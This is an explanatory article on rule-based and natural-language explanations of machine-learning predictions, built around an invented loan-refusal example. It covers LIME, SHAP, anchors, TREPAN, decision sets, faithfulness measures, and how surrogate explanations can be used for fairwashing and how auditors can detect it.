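# Rule-based and natural-language explanations of machine-learning predictions

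## The forms an explanation can take and how they are judged

A rule-based or natural-language explanation states, in if-then form or in ordinary sentences, why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. The model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes in a list of features (facts about a case, such as a person's income or the pixels of a scan) and returns a prediction, such as a probability of default or a diagnosis. Expert systems of the 1970s could justify a conclusion by listing the hand-written rules behind it, but a model learned from data usually contains no rules to list. It may consist of millions of numbers, or of hundreds of decision trees whose outputs are added together, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction by reading these directly. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to explain such predictions.

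Some models need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting mail by postal code, a well-studied problem where people trust the system even though it makes mistakes. They trace the demand for explanations to gaps in how designers state a problem. A lender may want fair decisions but train its model only to predict default. The model's accuracy score then gives no information about fairness, though an explanation might.

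Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for explanations. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers praised models as interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, still had to distinguish interpretability (how a model reached its output) from explainability (why it did). Narrower terms are more useful, and a concrete example makes them easier to tell apart.

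### One loan refusal, explained four ways

In an invented example, Dana asks a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank's model adds up the outputs of 400 decision trees trained on past loans and returns a probability that the borrower will default. The bank refuses anyone whose probability is above 25%. The model's estimate is 16% for the average applicant and 42% for Dana. The model uses six features, and the last column shows how far each one moved Dana's estimate away from the average.

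| Feature | Dana's value | Feature weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 43% | +12 |
| Credit score | 640 | +9 |
| Late payments in two years | 2 | +5 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | +2 |
| Loan amount | $15,000 | +1 |
| Annual income | $48,000 | −3 |

The bank could send her any of these:

- An if-then rule: "If the debt-to-income ratio is above 40% and the credit score is below 660, the model predicts refusal."
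- Feature weights put into a sentence: "Your debt-to-income ratio raised your estimated risk by 12 points, your credit score by 9 and your late payments by 5, while your income lowered it by 3."
- A free-text justification by a language model: "You started your current job only recently, and with your existing debts a loss of income would make repayment difficult."
- A statement that cites a source: "Your debt-to-income ratio of 43% exceeds the 40% limit in the bank's responsible-lending guideline."

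Dana learns from the rule which two facts were together enough for a refusal, and she can check whether the same rule would apply to her neighbour. She doesn't learn that her late payments also counted. She also doesn't learn what would get her approved, because the rule covers only people who meet both conditions, and someone who avoids one of them may still be refused for another reason. Real rules are similar. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) extracted rules from a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website. One of them predicted a bad loan whenever the FICO score, a common US credit score, was 649 or lower.

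The sentence built from weights shows Dana the direction and size of each factor's effect, including that her income helped. It contains no thresholds, and she cannot tell from it how far the numbers apply beyond her own case. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this second weakness with film reviews. In a review containing "not bad", the word "not" gets a positive weight, and a reader who assumes the same for "not good" will predict the model's output wrongly. Dana could make a similar mistake by subtracting 12 points from her estimate to predict the effect of paying off her debts. The 12 points measure her difference from an average applicant, and the effect of a particular repayment could be larger or smaller.

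The free-text justification is the easiest of the four to follow, and it gives a line of reasoning (new job, possible loss of income, trouble repaying) that neither the rule nor the weights contain. But the language model wrote it from her application form and the outcome, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the text describes how the 400 trees reached that outcome. According to the weights, her short time in the job contributed 2 points out of a net 26, and the text omits her credit score.

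She can look up the guideline and dispute it. But the model may not use a 40% limit, since its trees were learned from repayment records and nobody put the guideline into them. An applicant with the same ratio and a credit score of 780 might have got the loan, even though the sentence about the guideline would have been just as true of that person.

### Local and global, readable and post-hoc

All four explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim use a rejected loan application as their example of the local kind, and suggest that global explanations matter more to someone looking for bias or for scientific patterns. A feature's importance can differ between the two. Loan amount, for example, might be among the most important features across all applicants but have moved Dana's estimate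 by only one point.

All four are also post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a model that was not built to be readable. The alternative is to build a readable model. In the strictest sense Lipton considers, a model is readable if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models in bail, parole and similar decisions, partly because she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the data are tables of meaningful features. Loan applications are data of this kind, so the bank may be able to replace its 400 trees with a readable model.

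A model's form doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Lipton points out that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who calls a model inherently interpretable should test that claim. Their cautionary example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers first treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

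Two methods of computing feature weights recur in later comparisons with rules and text. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear formula to the predictions, counting the copies nearest the original most. The formula's coefficients are the feature weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and reveals the case's features one at a time. Dana's debt ratio might add 8 points if it is revealed first and 16 if it is revealed last, so SHAP averages over every possible order (720 for six features). The resulting weights add up exactly to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction for the case, which LIME's usual settings don't guarantee.

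Both methods depend on choices that the recipient rarely hears about, such as which copies count as near or what replaces a feature not yet revealed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six weighting methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order of the features. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading weights as causes, since most methods measure associations relative to some reference population.

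### Coverage, precision and fidelity

Suppose the bank runs its model on 1,000 past applications and the model predicts refusal for 200 of them. Dana's rule applies to 120 of the 1,000, and the model predicts refusal for 114 of those 120. The rule's coverage, the share of cases to which it applies, is 12%. Its precision, the share of those cases in which the model predicts refusal, is 114 out of 120, or 95%. Precision here does not depend on whether those 120 people would have repaid. Raising coverage tends to lower precision, and vice versa. If the bank drops the condition on debt, the rule might apply to 300 applicants, with the model predicting refusal for 150 of them, so coverage rises to 30% and precision falls to 50%.

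The bank might instead train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and show people that. If a small decision tree agrees with the original model on 920 of the 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 92%. Rudin objects that a surrogate that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a person given one explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of them. The error rate can be higher among people who were refused, who most want a reason. If all 80 disagreements fall among the 200 refusals, the tree would have approved 40% of the people the bank turned away. Even a model that approved everyone would have 80% fidelity, because the bank approved 800 of the applications.

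### Faithfulness and plausibility

A surrogate with high fidelity may also work differently from the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what determined the model's output, and Rudin uses models that predict rearrest to show how an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Most such models use age and criminal history and have no input for race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly accurately with a rule about race, and a defendant would then receive a reason that the model never used. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She argues that the fit could not show this, whether or not COMPAS does depend on race.

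Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity to test faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Rudin's example contradicts this assumption. Other tests alter the input. One keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency), while another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness). Suppose that Dana's debt ratio and her credit score were each enough to get her application refused. An explanation that names only the debt ratio then does perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because her credit score still leads to a refusal after the ratio is deleted. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the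 same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It recommends justifying the choice of measure by what the explanation claims and by the setting, and works through this for the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down. A claim that a method is "faithful" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

Plausibility is the degree to which people find an explanation convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Dana's free-text justification is plausible because it resembles what a loan officer might have written, but that resemblance is no evidence of how the trees made the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human ratings, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They suspect that the worst case is a judge in court who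 believes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a rearrest prediction. Language models can easily produce such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness, and cites studies in which people found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

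A faithful explanation can look implausible because the model it describes relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The words that drove its predictions included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. This implausible explanation showed that the classifier should not be deployed, but a developer who selected explanations for plausibility would have discarded it.

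A more faithful explanation can also be harder to read. A printout of all 400 trees would be a perfectly faithful account of Dana's refusal, but it would be of no use to her. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

### Simulatability, and what an explanation is for

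Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output. In a forward test, a bank clerk reads some explanations and then predicts the model's output for a given applicant. In a counterfactual test, the clerk predicts what the output would have been if the same applicant's debt ratio had been 35%. Because people can decline to guess, Ribeiro and colleagues also define human precision, the share of a person's predictions that are correct, leaving out the cases where they made none. A clerk who makes a prediction in 40 of 100 cases and gets 36 right has a human precision of 90%.

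How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how well it helps them predict a model's behavior. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found in user tests that ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped people forecast the model's output on altered inputs. Fluency isn't a reliable guide either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained the answers of three question-answering models and measured how much each explanation improved forecasts of the models' answers to other questions. A stiff template that quoted the most influential sentence of the source text raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence more smoothly, the gain was about 2 points. The forecaster was also a language model, so the size of these effects in people is unknown.

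People use explanations to predict a model's output, but also to catch its errors, contest a decision and learn about the world. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a loan example to argue that different purposes require different explanations. An applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer to see only the few factors that mattered most. A compliance officer checking for illegal use of gender needs to see every factor, however small. In their experiments with simulated users and then with people, faithful explanations helped with spotting a forbidden feature and with forward prediction, while counterfactual prediction depended on robustness, meaning that similar cases receive similar explanations. They tested only feature weights, so the pattern may not hold for rules or text.

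Lipton sets two conditions for contesting a decision. The person must be able to check the explanation's claims and must have a way to change the outcome if a claim proves false. Dana's rule meets the first condition reasonably well, because if the bank counted a debt she had already repaid, she can show it. Her free-text justification gives her much less to dispute, and even successfully disputing what it says about her time in the job probably would not change the prediction.

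An explanation can help users catch errors without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not show what the model had relied on.

A faithful explanation can do the most damage when people use it to learn about the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The explanation "asthma lowers the predicted risk" was faithful to the model and would have helped anyone trying to forecast its output. It also matched the hospital's records, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. But a hospital that concluded that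 asthma itself lowers the risk of death, and used the model to decide who needed urgent care, would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive.

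## Models made of rules, and rules extracted from other models

A bank that wants to explain its decisions with rules can replace its 400 trees with a model made of rules, or it can keep the trees and extract rules that imitate them. The advantage of the first option is that the rules themselves make the decisions, but finding the reason for a particular decision can take more work than their readable form suggests. Extracted rules can give people a false idea of the model even when their fidelity is high.

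### How trees, lists and sets reach a prediction

A decision tree puts a case through a series of tests, each on one feature, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Suppose the bank replaced its model with this single tree:

- Does the applicant have two or more late payments?
  - If so, is the loan above $20,000?
    - If so, refuse.
    - If not, test the debt-to-income ratio and then the credit score. Refuse if the ratio is above 40% and the score is below 660, and approve otherwise.
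  - If not, test the ratio and the score in the same way.

Dana has two late payments, wants $15,000, and has a ratio of 43% and a score of 640, so four tests lead to her refusal. Every applicant follows exactly one path, so a tree gives each applicant one prediction. Each path is also a rule whose conditions are the test results along it.

A rule list is a sequence of rules in a fixed order. The first rule whose conditions hold makes the prediction, and a default rule at the end catches everyone else:

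1. If the applicant earns over $100,000 and has over five years in the job, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the ratio is above 40%, the score is below 660 and there are two or more late payments, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has over five years in the job and wants less than $10,000, approve.
4. Otherwise, if the ratio is above 40% and the score is below 660, refuse.
5. Otherwise, approve.

Dana is refused under Rule 2. The fourth rule looks as simple as the others, but it applies only to people whom the first three don't cover, so nobody can use it correctly without reading those as well. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) make this their main complaint against rule lists in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. They add that later rules cover ever narrower groups, and that when a model has to tell several classes apart, most of the classes are described only by these narrower rules.

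Lakkaraju and her co-authors prefer rule sets, also called decision sets, in which each rule applies independently and the order doesn't matter. But a case may match no rule, or several that disagree. Suppose one rule refuses applicants with a ratio above 40% and a score below 660, and another approves anyone who earns over $45,000 and wants $15,000 or less. Dana matches both. Someone with a 30% ratio and an income of $40,000 matches neither. A rule set therefore needs a default prediction and a way of breaking ties. They used the most common class as the default and broke ties in favour of the rule with the best F1 score on the training data (a measure that combines precision with the share of a class that the rule finds). The default or the tie-break decided between 14% and 22% of the cases in their datasets, and the text of a single rule did not fully explain those predictions.

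*Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2016) describes models in which every rule predicts the same class, and a case is assigned to that class if it matches any one of them. Such rules cannot contradict each other. The drawback is that everyone in the other class gets the same uninformative reason, that no rule applied.

### Putting readability into the objective

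Most learning algorithms look for the most accurate model of a given form. *Interpretable Decision Sets* puts readability into the quantity that the algorithm maximises. The algorithm first collects candidate sets of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the training cases. It then looks for the rule set R with the highest value of

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R),

where the weights λ₁ to λ₇ are zero or positive and fix how much each term counts. In the table, N is the number of training cases, S the number of candidate sets of conditions, and L the number of conditions in the longest candidate. These constants only keep the terms from becoming negative.

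| Term | Definition | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | S − number of rules | few rules |
| f₂ | L × S − total number of conditions | short rules |
| f₃ | N × S² − cases shared by pairs of rules with the same prediction | little repetition |
| f₄ | N × S² − cases shared by pairs of rules with different predictions | little conflict |
| f₅ | number of classes that at least one rule predicts | a description of every class |
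| f₆ | N × S − cases that rules cover but classify wrongly | precise rules |
| f₇ | number of cases that at least one rule classifies correctly | wide correct coverage |

To see the trade-off, suppose the bank's rule set already contains the rule about ratio and score, which here predicts default, and the algorithm considers adding "if there are two or more late payments, predict default". The new rule covers 100 past borrowers, of whom 60 defaulted. The old rule already covers 45 of the 100, including 40 of the defaulters. Adding the new rule lowers f₁ and f₂ by 1 point each, f₃ by 45 for the borrowers both rules cover, and f₆ by 40 for the borrowers who did not default. It raises f₇ by 20 for the defaulters no existing rule covered. With equal weights, the total falls by 67 and the algorithm leaves the rule out. If f₇ counts five times as much as the others, the total rises by 13 and the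 algorithm adds the rule.

The choice of weights largely determines the model. Lakkaraju and her co-authors tuned their weights on 5% of the data to find the most accurate rule set with at most 15 rules, at most 10% overlap and at most 15% of cases uncovered. Maximizing the objective exactly is computationally hard. But the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a rule adds less to a large set than to a small one, and a known search method for such objectives guarantees about two fifths of the best possible value on average.

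On the records of some 150,000 patients with one of six diseases, the method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions. CN2, an older rule learner that does not optimize for low overlap or brevity, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions. The shorter rule set was somewhat less accurate, with an AUC of 61.2 (50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking), against 64.8 for CN2 and 64.2 for an ensemble of 50 boosted trees. On bail and school records, it scored 1.5 and 2.1 points below the boosted trees, respectively. A Bayesian rule list trained on the patient data had 11 rules, but none of them predicted either of the two rare blood cancers.

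### Extracting a tree with TREPAN

If the bank keeps its 400 trees, it can still train a readable surrogate. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. TREPAN sends inputs to the network and records the predictions, without using the network's internals, so it would work equally well on the bank's model.

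1. TREPAN runs the model on the training applications and replaces the true outcomes with the model's predictions. The tree will learn what the model does, including its mistakes.
2. It picks the node where a further split could raise fidelity most. The score of a node is the share of cases that reach it multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the model disagree. A node that 30% of applicants reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03. One that 10% reach, with 40% disagreement, scores 0.04 and comes first.
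3. It gathers enough cases to choose a good test for that node. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data here, because few training cases reach the lower parts of a tree. If only 150 real applicants have a ratio above 40% and two late payments, TREPAN invents 850 more who meet those conditions and queries the model about each. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for every split.
4. It chooses the single test that best separates refusals from approvals, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result may take the form "at least two of these three hold: ratio above 40%, score below 660, two or more late payments". Such a test replaces several ordinary branches, although it is harder to read than a single condition.
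5. It turns a node into a leaf once enough queries have shown, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the cases there get the same prediction. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.
6. It measures fidelity on applications that played no part in growing the tree.

Craven and Shavlik tested this on four datasets and found fidelity of 94.1% for heart disease, 95.9% for votes in the US Congress, 92.4% for protein-coding regions of DNA and 85.7% for promoters, the DNA sequences where the reading of a gene begins. The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right in 84.5% of cases, the extracted tree in 81.8% and the C4.5 tree in 71.0%. On the protein-coding data, C4.5's trees had 155 internal nodes on average and the trees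 extracted by TREPAN had 10.

TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it can query the model about unrealistic cases, such as a person with an income of $15,000 and a loan of $200,000. The tree then uses some of its few splits on people who never apply. Later methods changed the form of the surrogate. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) build theirs from a few small rule sets, each describing the model's behaviour in one region of the data.

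### When 95% fidelity hides a group

A surrogate's errors can be concentrated in one age group, just as they can among refused applicants. Suppose the bank extracts a small tree from its 400-tree model, and the two agree on 950 of 1,000 applications. The model has no input for age, but applicants under 25 have often been in their job a short time and have a low income. The model penalises this combination heavily and the small tree never tests for it, so the 50 disagreements could mostly involve applicants under 25.

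| Applicants | Number | Model refuses | Surrogate refuses | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 100 | 60 | 15 | 55% |
| 25 or older | 900 | 140 | 135 | 99.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 95% |

For young applicants, the surrogate agrees with the model only slightly more than half the time. The model refuses 60% of young applicants and about 16% of the others, while the surrogate refuses exactly 15% of each group. An inspector who saw only the surrogate and its 95% fidelity would conclude that the bank treats both groups alike.

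A surrogate tree can leave out important splits by accident or by design. In *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, Wilhelm and Zweig (2024) consider a model that never gives a positive decision to one subgroup. They show that the system's operator can push the surrogate tree's test for group membership arbitrarily far down, where a reader may overlook it or a size limit may cut it off. They had expected the test to appear near the top.

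### Sufficient reasons, and why they are hard to read off

Suppose the bank avoids surrogates and uses the tree from the start of this section as its model. The obvious explanation to give Dana is her path through the tree, which has four conditions: two or more late payments, a loan of $20,000 or less, a ratio above 40% and a score below 660. The loan condition is absurd as a reason for refusal. Dana might infer that she should have asked for more money, but the tree always refuses loans above $20,000 to applicants with two late payments.

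An abductive explanation leaves out such conditions. Let F be the set of all possible inputs, κ the function that the model computes, and v the input for the case at hand, with prediction κ(v) = c. A set X of features is sufficient for the prediction if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

If X is sufficient, anyone who has the same values as Dana on the features in X gets the same prediction, whatever their other features are. X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is. It is "smallest" only in this sense, so a case may have several abductive explanations of different lengths. Sufficiency is a stricter standard than high rule precision. In the earlier example with the 400 trees, Dana's rule was not sufficient because six of the 120 applicants who met it got their loans.

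To find an abductive explanation, one can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining ones still guarantee the prediction. This is easy to check in a tree. The bank's tree has four leaves that approve applicants, and each requires either a ratio of at most 40% or a score of at least 660. Dana meets neither condition, so fixing both the ratio and the score is sufficient to rule out approval, but fixing only one of them is not.

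In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that, for any number of features, there is a tree with a path that tests all of them although one alone would guarantee the prediction. For some functions, even a minimum-size tree must have paths with redundant conditions. One published tree for judging tic-tac-toe positions has a path with five conditions, of which two are enough. Their algorithms remove redundant conditions in polynomial time, and almost instantly in practice. They worry most about settings such as medicine, where a needless condition could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

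Rule lists are worse, because the rule that made the prediction can omit part of the reason as well as include unnecessary conditions. Rule 2 refused Dana for her ratio, score and late payments. These are not sufficient, because rule 1 approves someone who shares them but earns $120,000 and has ten years in the job. Her time in the job must be part of the reason, though it isn't in rule 2, and adding it makes the late payments unnecessary. With only eight months in the job, she fails both approving rules above rule 4, and rule 4 would have refused her even without the late payments. So ratio, score and time in the job form an abductive explanation, and finding it meant reading rules both before and after the one that applied. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) give an abstract example of the same kind in *No silver bullet* and doubt that an average decision-maker could solve it by inspection.

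Explaining a prediction from a long list is computationally difficult. Checking that a set of features is sufficient means ruling out any applicant who shares those values but gets a different prediction. To reach a rule that gives a different prediction, an applicant must fail at least one condition in every earlier rule, but failing a condition in one rule may satisfy a condition in another. Finding a consistent combination is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems in polynomial time.

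Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether a rule list's prediction can change is NP-complete. Their proof turns a satisfiability problem into a rule list. Each requirement becomes a rule that predicts 0 for any input that violates it, and the rule after them predicts 1 for all remaining inputs. An input gets a 1 only if it meets every requirement, so a method for deciding whether the prediction can change would also solve satisfiability. They also cite an earlier proof that finding one abductive explanation for a rule list's prediction is hard.

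They conclude that even readable models need software to explain them. Such software exists and is fast on the lists people use in practice, so the bank could compute Dana's reason even if she could not find it herself. How much this counts against readable models depends on what one wants from them. Izza and colleagues' case against the interpretability of trees assumes that interpretable means succinct. Dana's full path was longer than necessary, but it was true and sufficient, and she could check every step. The formal definition also covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones, unless someone lists the impossible ones in advance. Without that list, an explanation may include a condition that only excludes people who could not exist.

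### Conflict and redundancy in the output of standard tools

A rule in a rule set can serve directly as an abductive explanation if no rule with a different prediction applies to the same input and the rule has no redundant conditions. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) prove this for rules that test for exact values and check whether widely used software produces such rules.

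For each pair of rules with different predictions, researchers used a solver to look for a possible input that satisfies both, excluding impossible inputs such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. They found one for about 50% of such pairs on average in rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, and for 99% in those from Boomer, a library for learning boosted rules. They also found conflicts among anchors, the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues extract for single predictions. The percentages count pairs that could conflict on some input, so they don't measure how often conflicts occur in real cases. Researchers who design rule learners don't always check for such conflicts. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that *Interpretable Decision Sets* penalises overlap only on the training data, so two of its rules may still conflict on a new applicant.

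Trees have no such conflicts, but Siala and colleagues found many redundant conditions in them. Some were redundant within a rule, such as "ratio above 30%" next to "ratio above 40%". More often, a condition was redundant because other rules with the same prediction already covered everyone it excluded. The loan condition in Dana's path is of this type, since another path refuses people with two late payments and larger loans. This second type appeared in 175 of the 196 classification trees built with the toolkit scikit-learn and affected a third of their conditions on average. It appeared in 135 of the 177 trees built with Interpretable AI's software, which searches for optimal trees, and affected 10% of conditions. Orange and Boomer rules had hardly any redundant conditions.

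Siala and colleagues qualify their Boomer result by noting that boosting relies on rules that conflict on the same case. It builds a model from many weak rules, each of which adds to or subtracts from a score, and later rules correct the errors of earlier ones. The conflicts help make the model accurate, and no tie-breaking is needed because the contributions are added up. *Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome* uses a similar design, with ten rules extracted from a forest of trees. Each rule contributes one of two probabilities, depending on whether the patient meets its condition, and the model averages the ten. A doctor can follow that calculation on paper, but no single rule explains the result. With 97 rules, the average in the Boomer experiments, a model is almost as hard to follow as the bank's 400 trees.

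### Surrogates that make a model look better than it is

Many different surrogates can imitate the same model about equally well, and a company that wants to reassure people can choose among them. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to automate the choice. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. In the table above, the model's unfairness towards the young is 44 percentage points and the surrogate's is zero. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

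(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules,

and returns many candidates for different values of β and λ. They tried it on random forests trained on two well-known datasets and selected, among the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, the one with the highest fidelity.

| Dataset and sensitive feature | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity |
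|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism (race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed gender second in the income model and last in the rule list. The recidivism result is weaker evidence than the income result, because its list disagrees with the model in a quarter of cases, which should make any auditor suspicious. A company that had found the income list could also have used it in place of the forest, and its published reasons would then have been true.

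Reassuring one person at a time is easier still, because a local surrogate only has to agree with the model on that person's case. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the income model, and for whom the model was noticeably unfair in a neighbourhood of similar cases. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had zero unfairness in that neighbourhood, so a woman who complained could be given an explanation that matched her prediction and showed no discrimination.

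A surrogate can also mislead by leaving out the features people object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this is possible even at 100% fidelity. Their proof uses two features that always have the same value, one acceptable and one prohibited. The model uses the prohibited feature and the surrogate uses the acceptable one, so their predictions always match. In real data, such features match only approximately, but the match can be close enough to mislead people.

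Lakkaraju and Bastani used bail decisions to test the effect on people. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use. The students were clearest about excluding race and gender, and they most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model designed to be unacceptable, a set of readable rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. They made three surrogate rule sets from this model, all with fidelity between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and answered whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

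| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the wanted features | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 70% |
| Surrogate with the wanted features but not race or gender | 88% |

The students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. Around ten people saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a jump from about 10% to 70% or more is too large to attribute to chance. In their written comments, the students also cited race and gender as the deciding factor. The question measured stated trust, and nobody in the study used the model to make a bail decision.

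### Audits and defences

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried one defence. They let six other students explore the model interactively, for instance by requesting its rules separately for defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. This defence works if the user knows which question to ask and the company doesn't control the answers.

An auditor can also compute fidelity separately for each group, which in the bank's case would expose the gap between 55% and 99.4%. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews this test and its limits. Any imperfect surrogate will fit some groups better than others, so a gap is only a warning sign, and no known method rules out fairwashing in general. The auditor also has to choose the right groups to compare. If the bank's inspector compares men with women, the problem with young applicants may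 not appear. Detection of manipulated feature weights has improved. In a replicated attack, a score called AXE, from *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), consistently ranked the correct explanation above the doctored ones. That experiment covered LIME and SHAP but not rules.

All these checks assume that the auditor is querying the real model. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that answers auditors' queries with a fair surrogate model but uses a discriminatory one on its customers. Fidelity would look perfect in every group, because the auditor would be comparing the surrogate with itself. They argue that an auditor with a single source cannot detect this, and propose comparing the company's answers with a second, independent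 source of its decisions. For the bank, that source might be refusal letters that applicants gave to a consumer group. The letters need not match the audit data exactly, because the method includes a statistical model of how much the two sources should differ when the company is honest.

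## If-then rules for a single prediction

A surrogate for a whole model has to describe every applicant, and its errors can be concentrated in one group. The bank can instead look for a rule that explains Dana's refusal and applies only to people who share certain facts with her. The best-known way to find such rules is the anchor method of Ribeiro and colleagues, which needs no access to the model's internals. A program sends altered copies of a case to the model, records the predictions, and searches for a short rule such that the prediction almost never changes while the rule's conditions hold.

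### What counts as an anchor

An anchor for a case x is a rule A that is true of x and under which the model f almost always makes the same prediction as it does for x, whatever the other features are. To check this, the program tests f on variations sampled from a perturbation distribution D. For tabular data, the samples are based on real cases. To test the rule "ratio above 40%", the program picks a past application at random, gives it a debt ratio above 40% and leaves the rest of the row unchanged. For text, it replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. For images, it keeps the patches that the rule names and covers the rest with another picture.

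Rule precision, prec(A), and coverage, cov(A), now refer to samples from D instead of real applications. The user sets a threshold τ for precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues put at 95%. Since nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model, the program estimates it and accepts a small chance δ of being wrong (5% in their experiments). The task is then to

maximise cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

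The task would be trivial if coverage were not the objective, because a rule that lists all of Dana's values has perfect precision but applies to almost nobody else.

The threshold τ sets the minimum precision, so at least 95% of applicants who meet the rule should get the stated prediction. δ limits the chance that an unlucky sample leads the program to accept a rule whose true precision is below τ. Both refer to precision on altered applications drawn from D. People with heavy debts also tend to differ from others in income and late payments, so a rule that is 95% precise on altered applications may be more or less precise on the real people who meet its conditions.

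### One search, with sample counts

If each feature can supply one condition, Dana's six features allow 63 rules, and a program could test them all. A 40-word review allows about a trillion, so the search starts from the empty rule, which applies to everyone, and adds one condition at a time. Suppose the bank sets τ at 90% and keeps the two best rules after each round.

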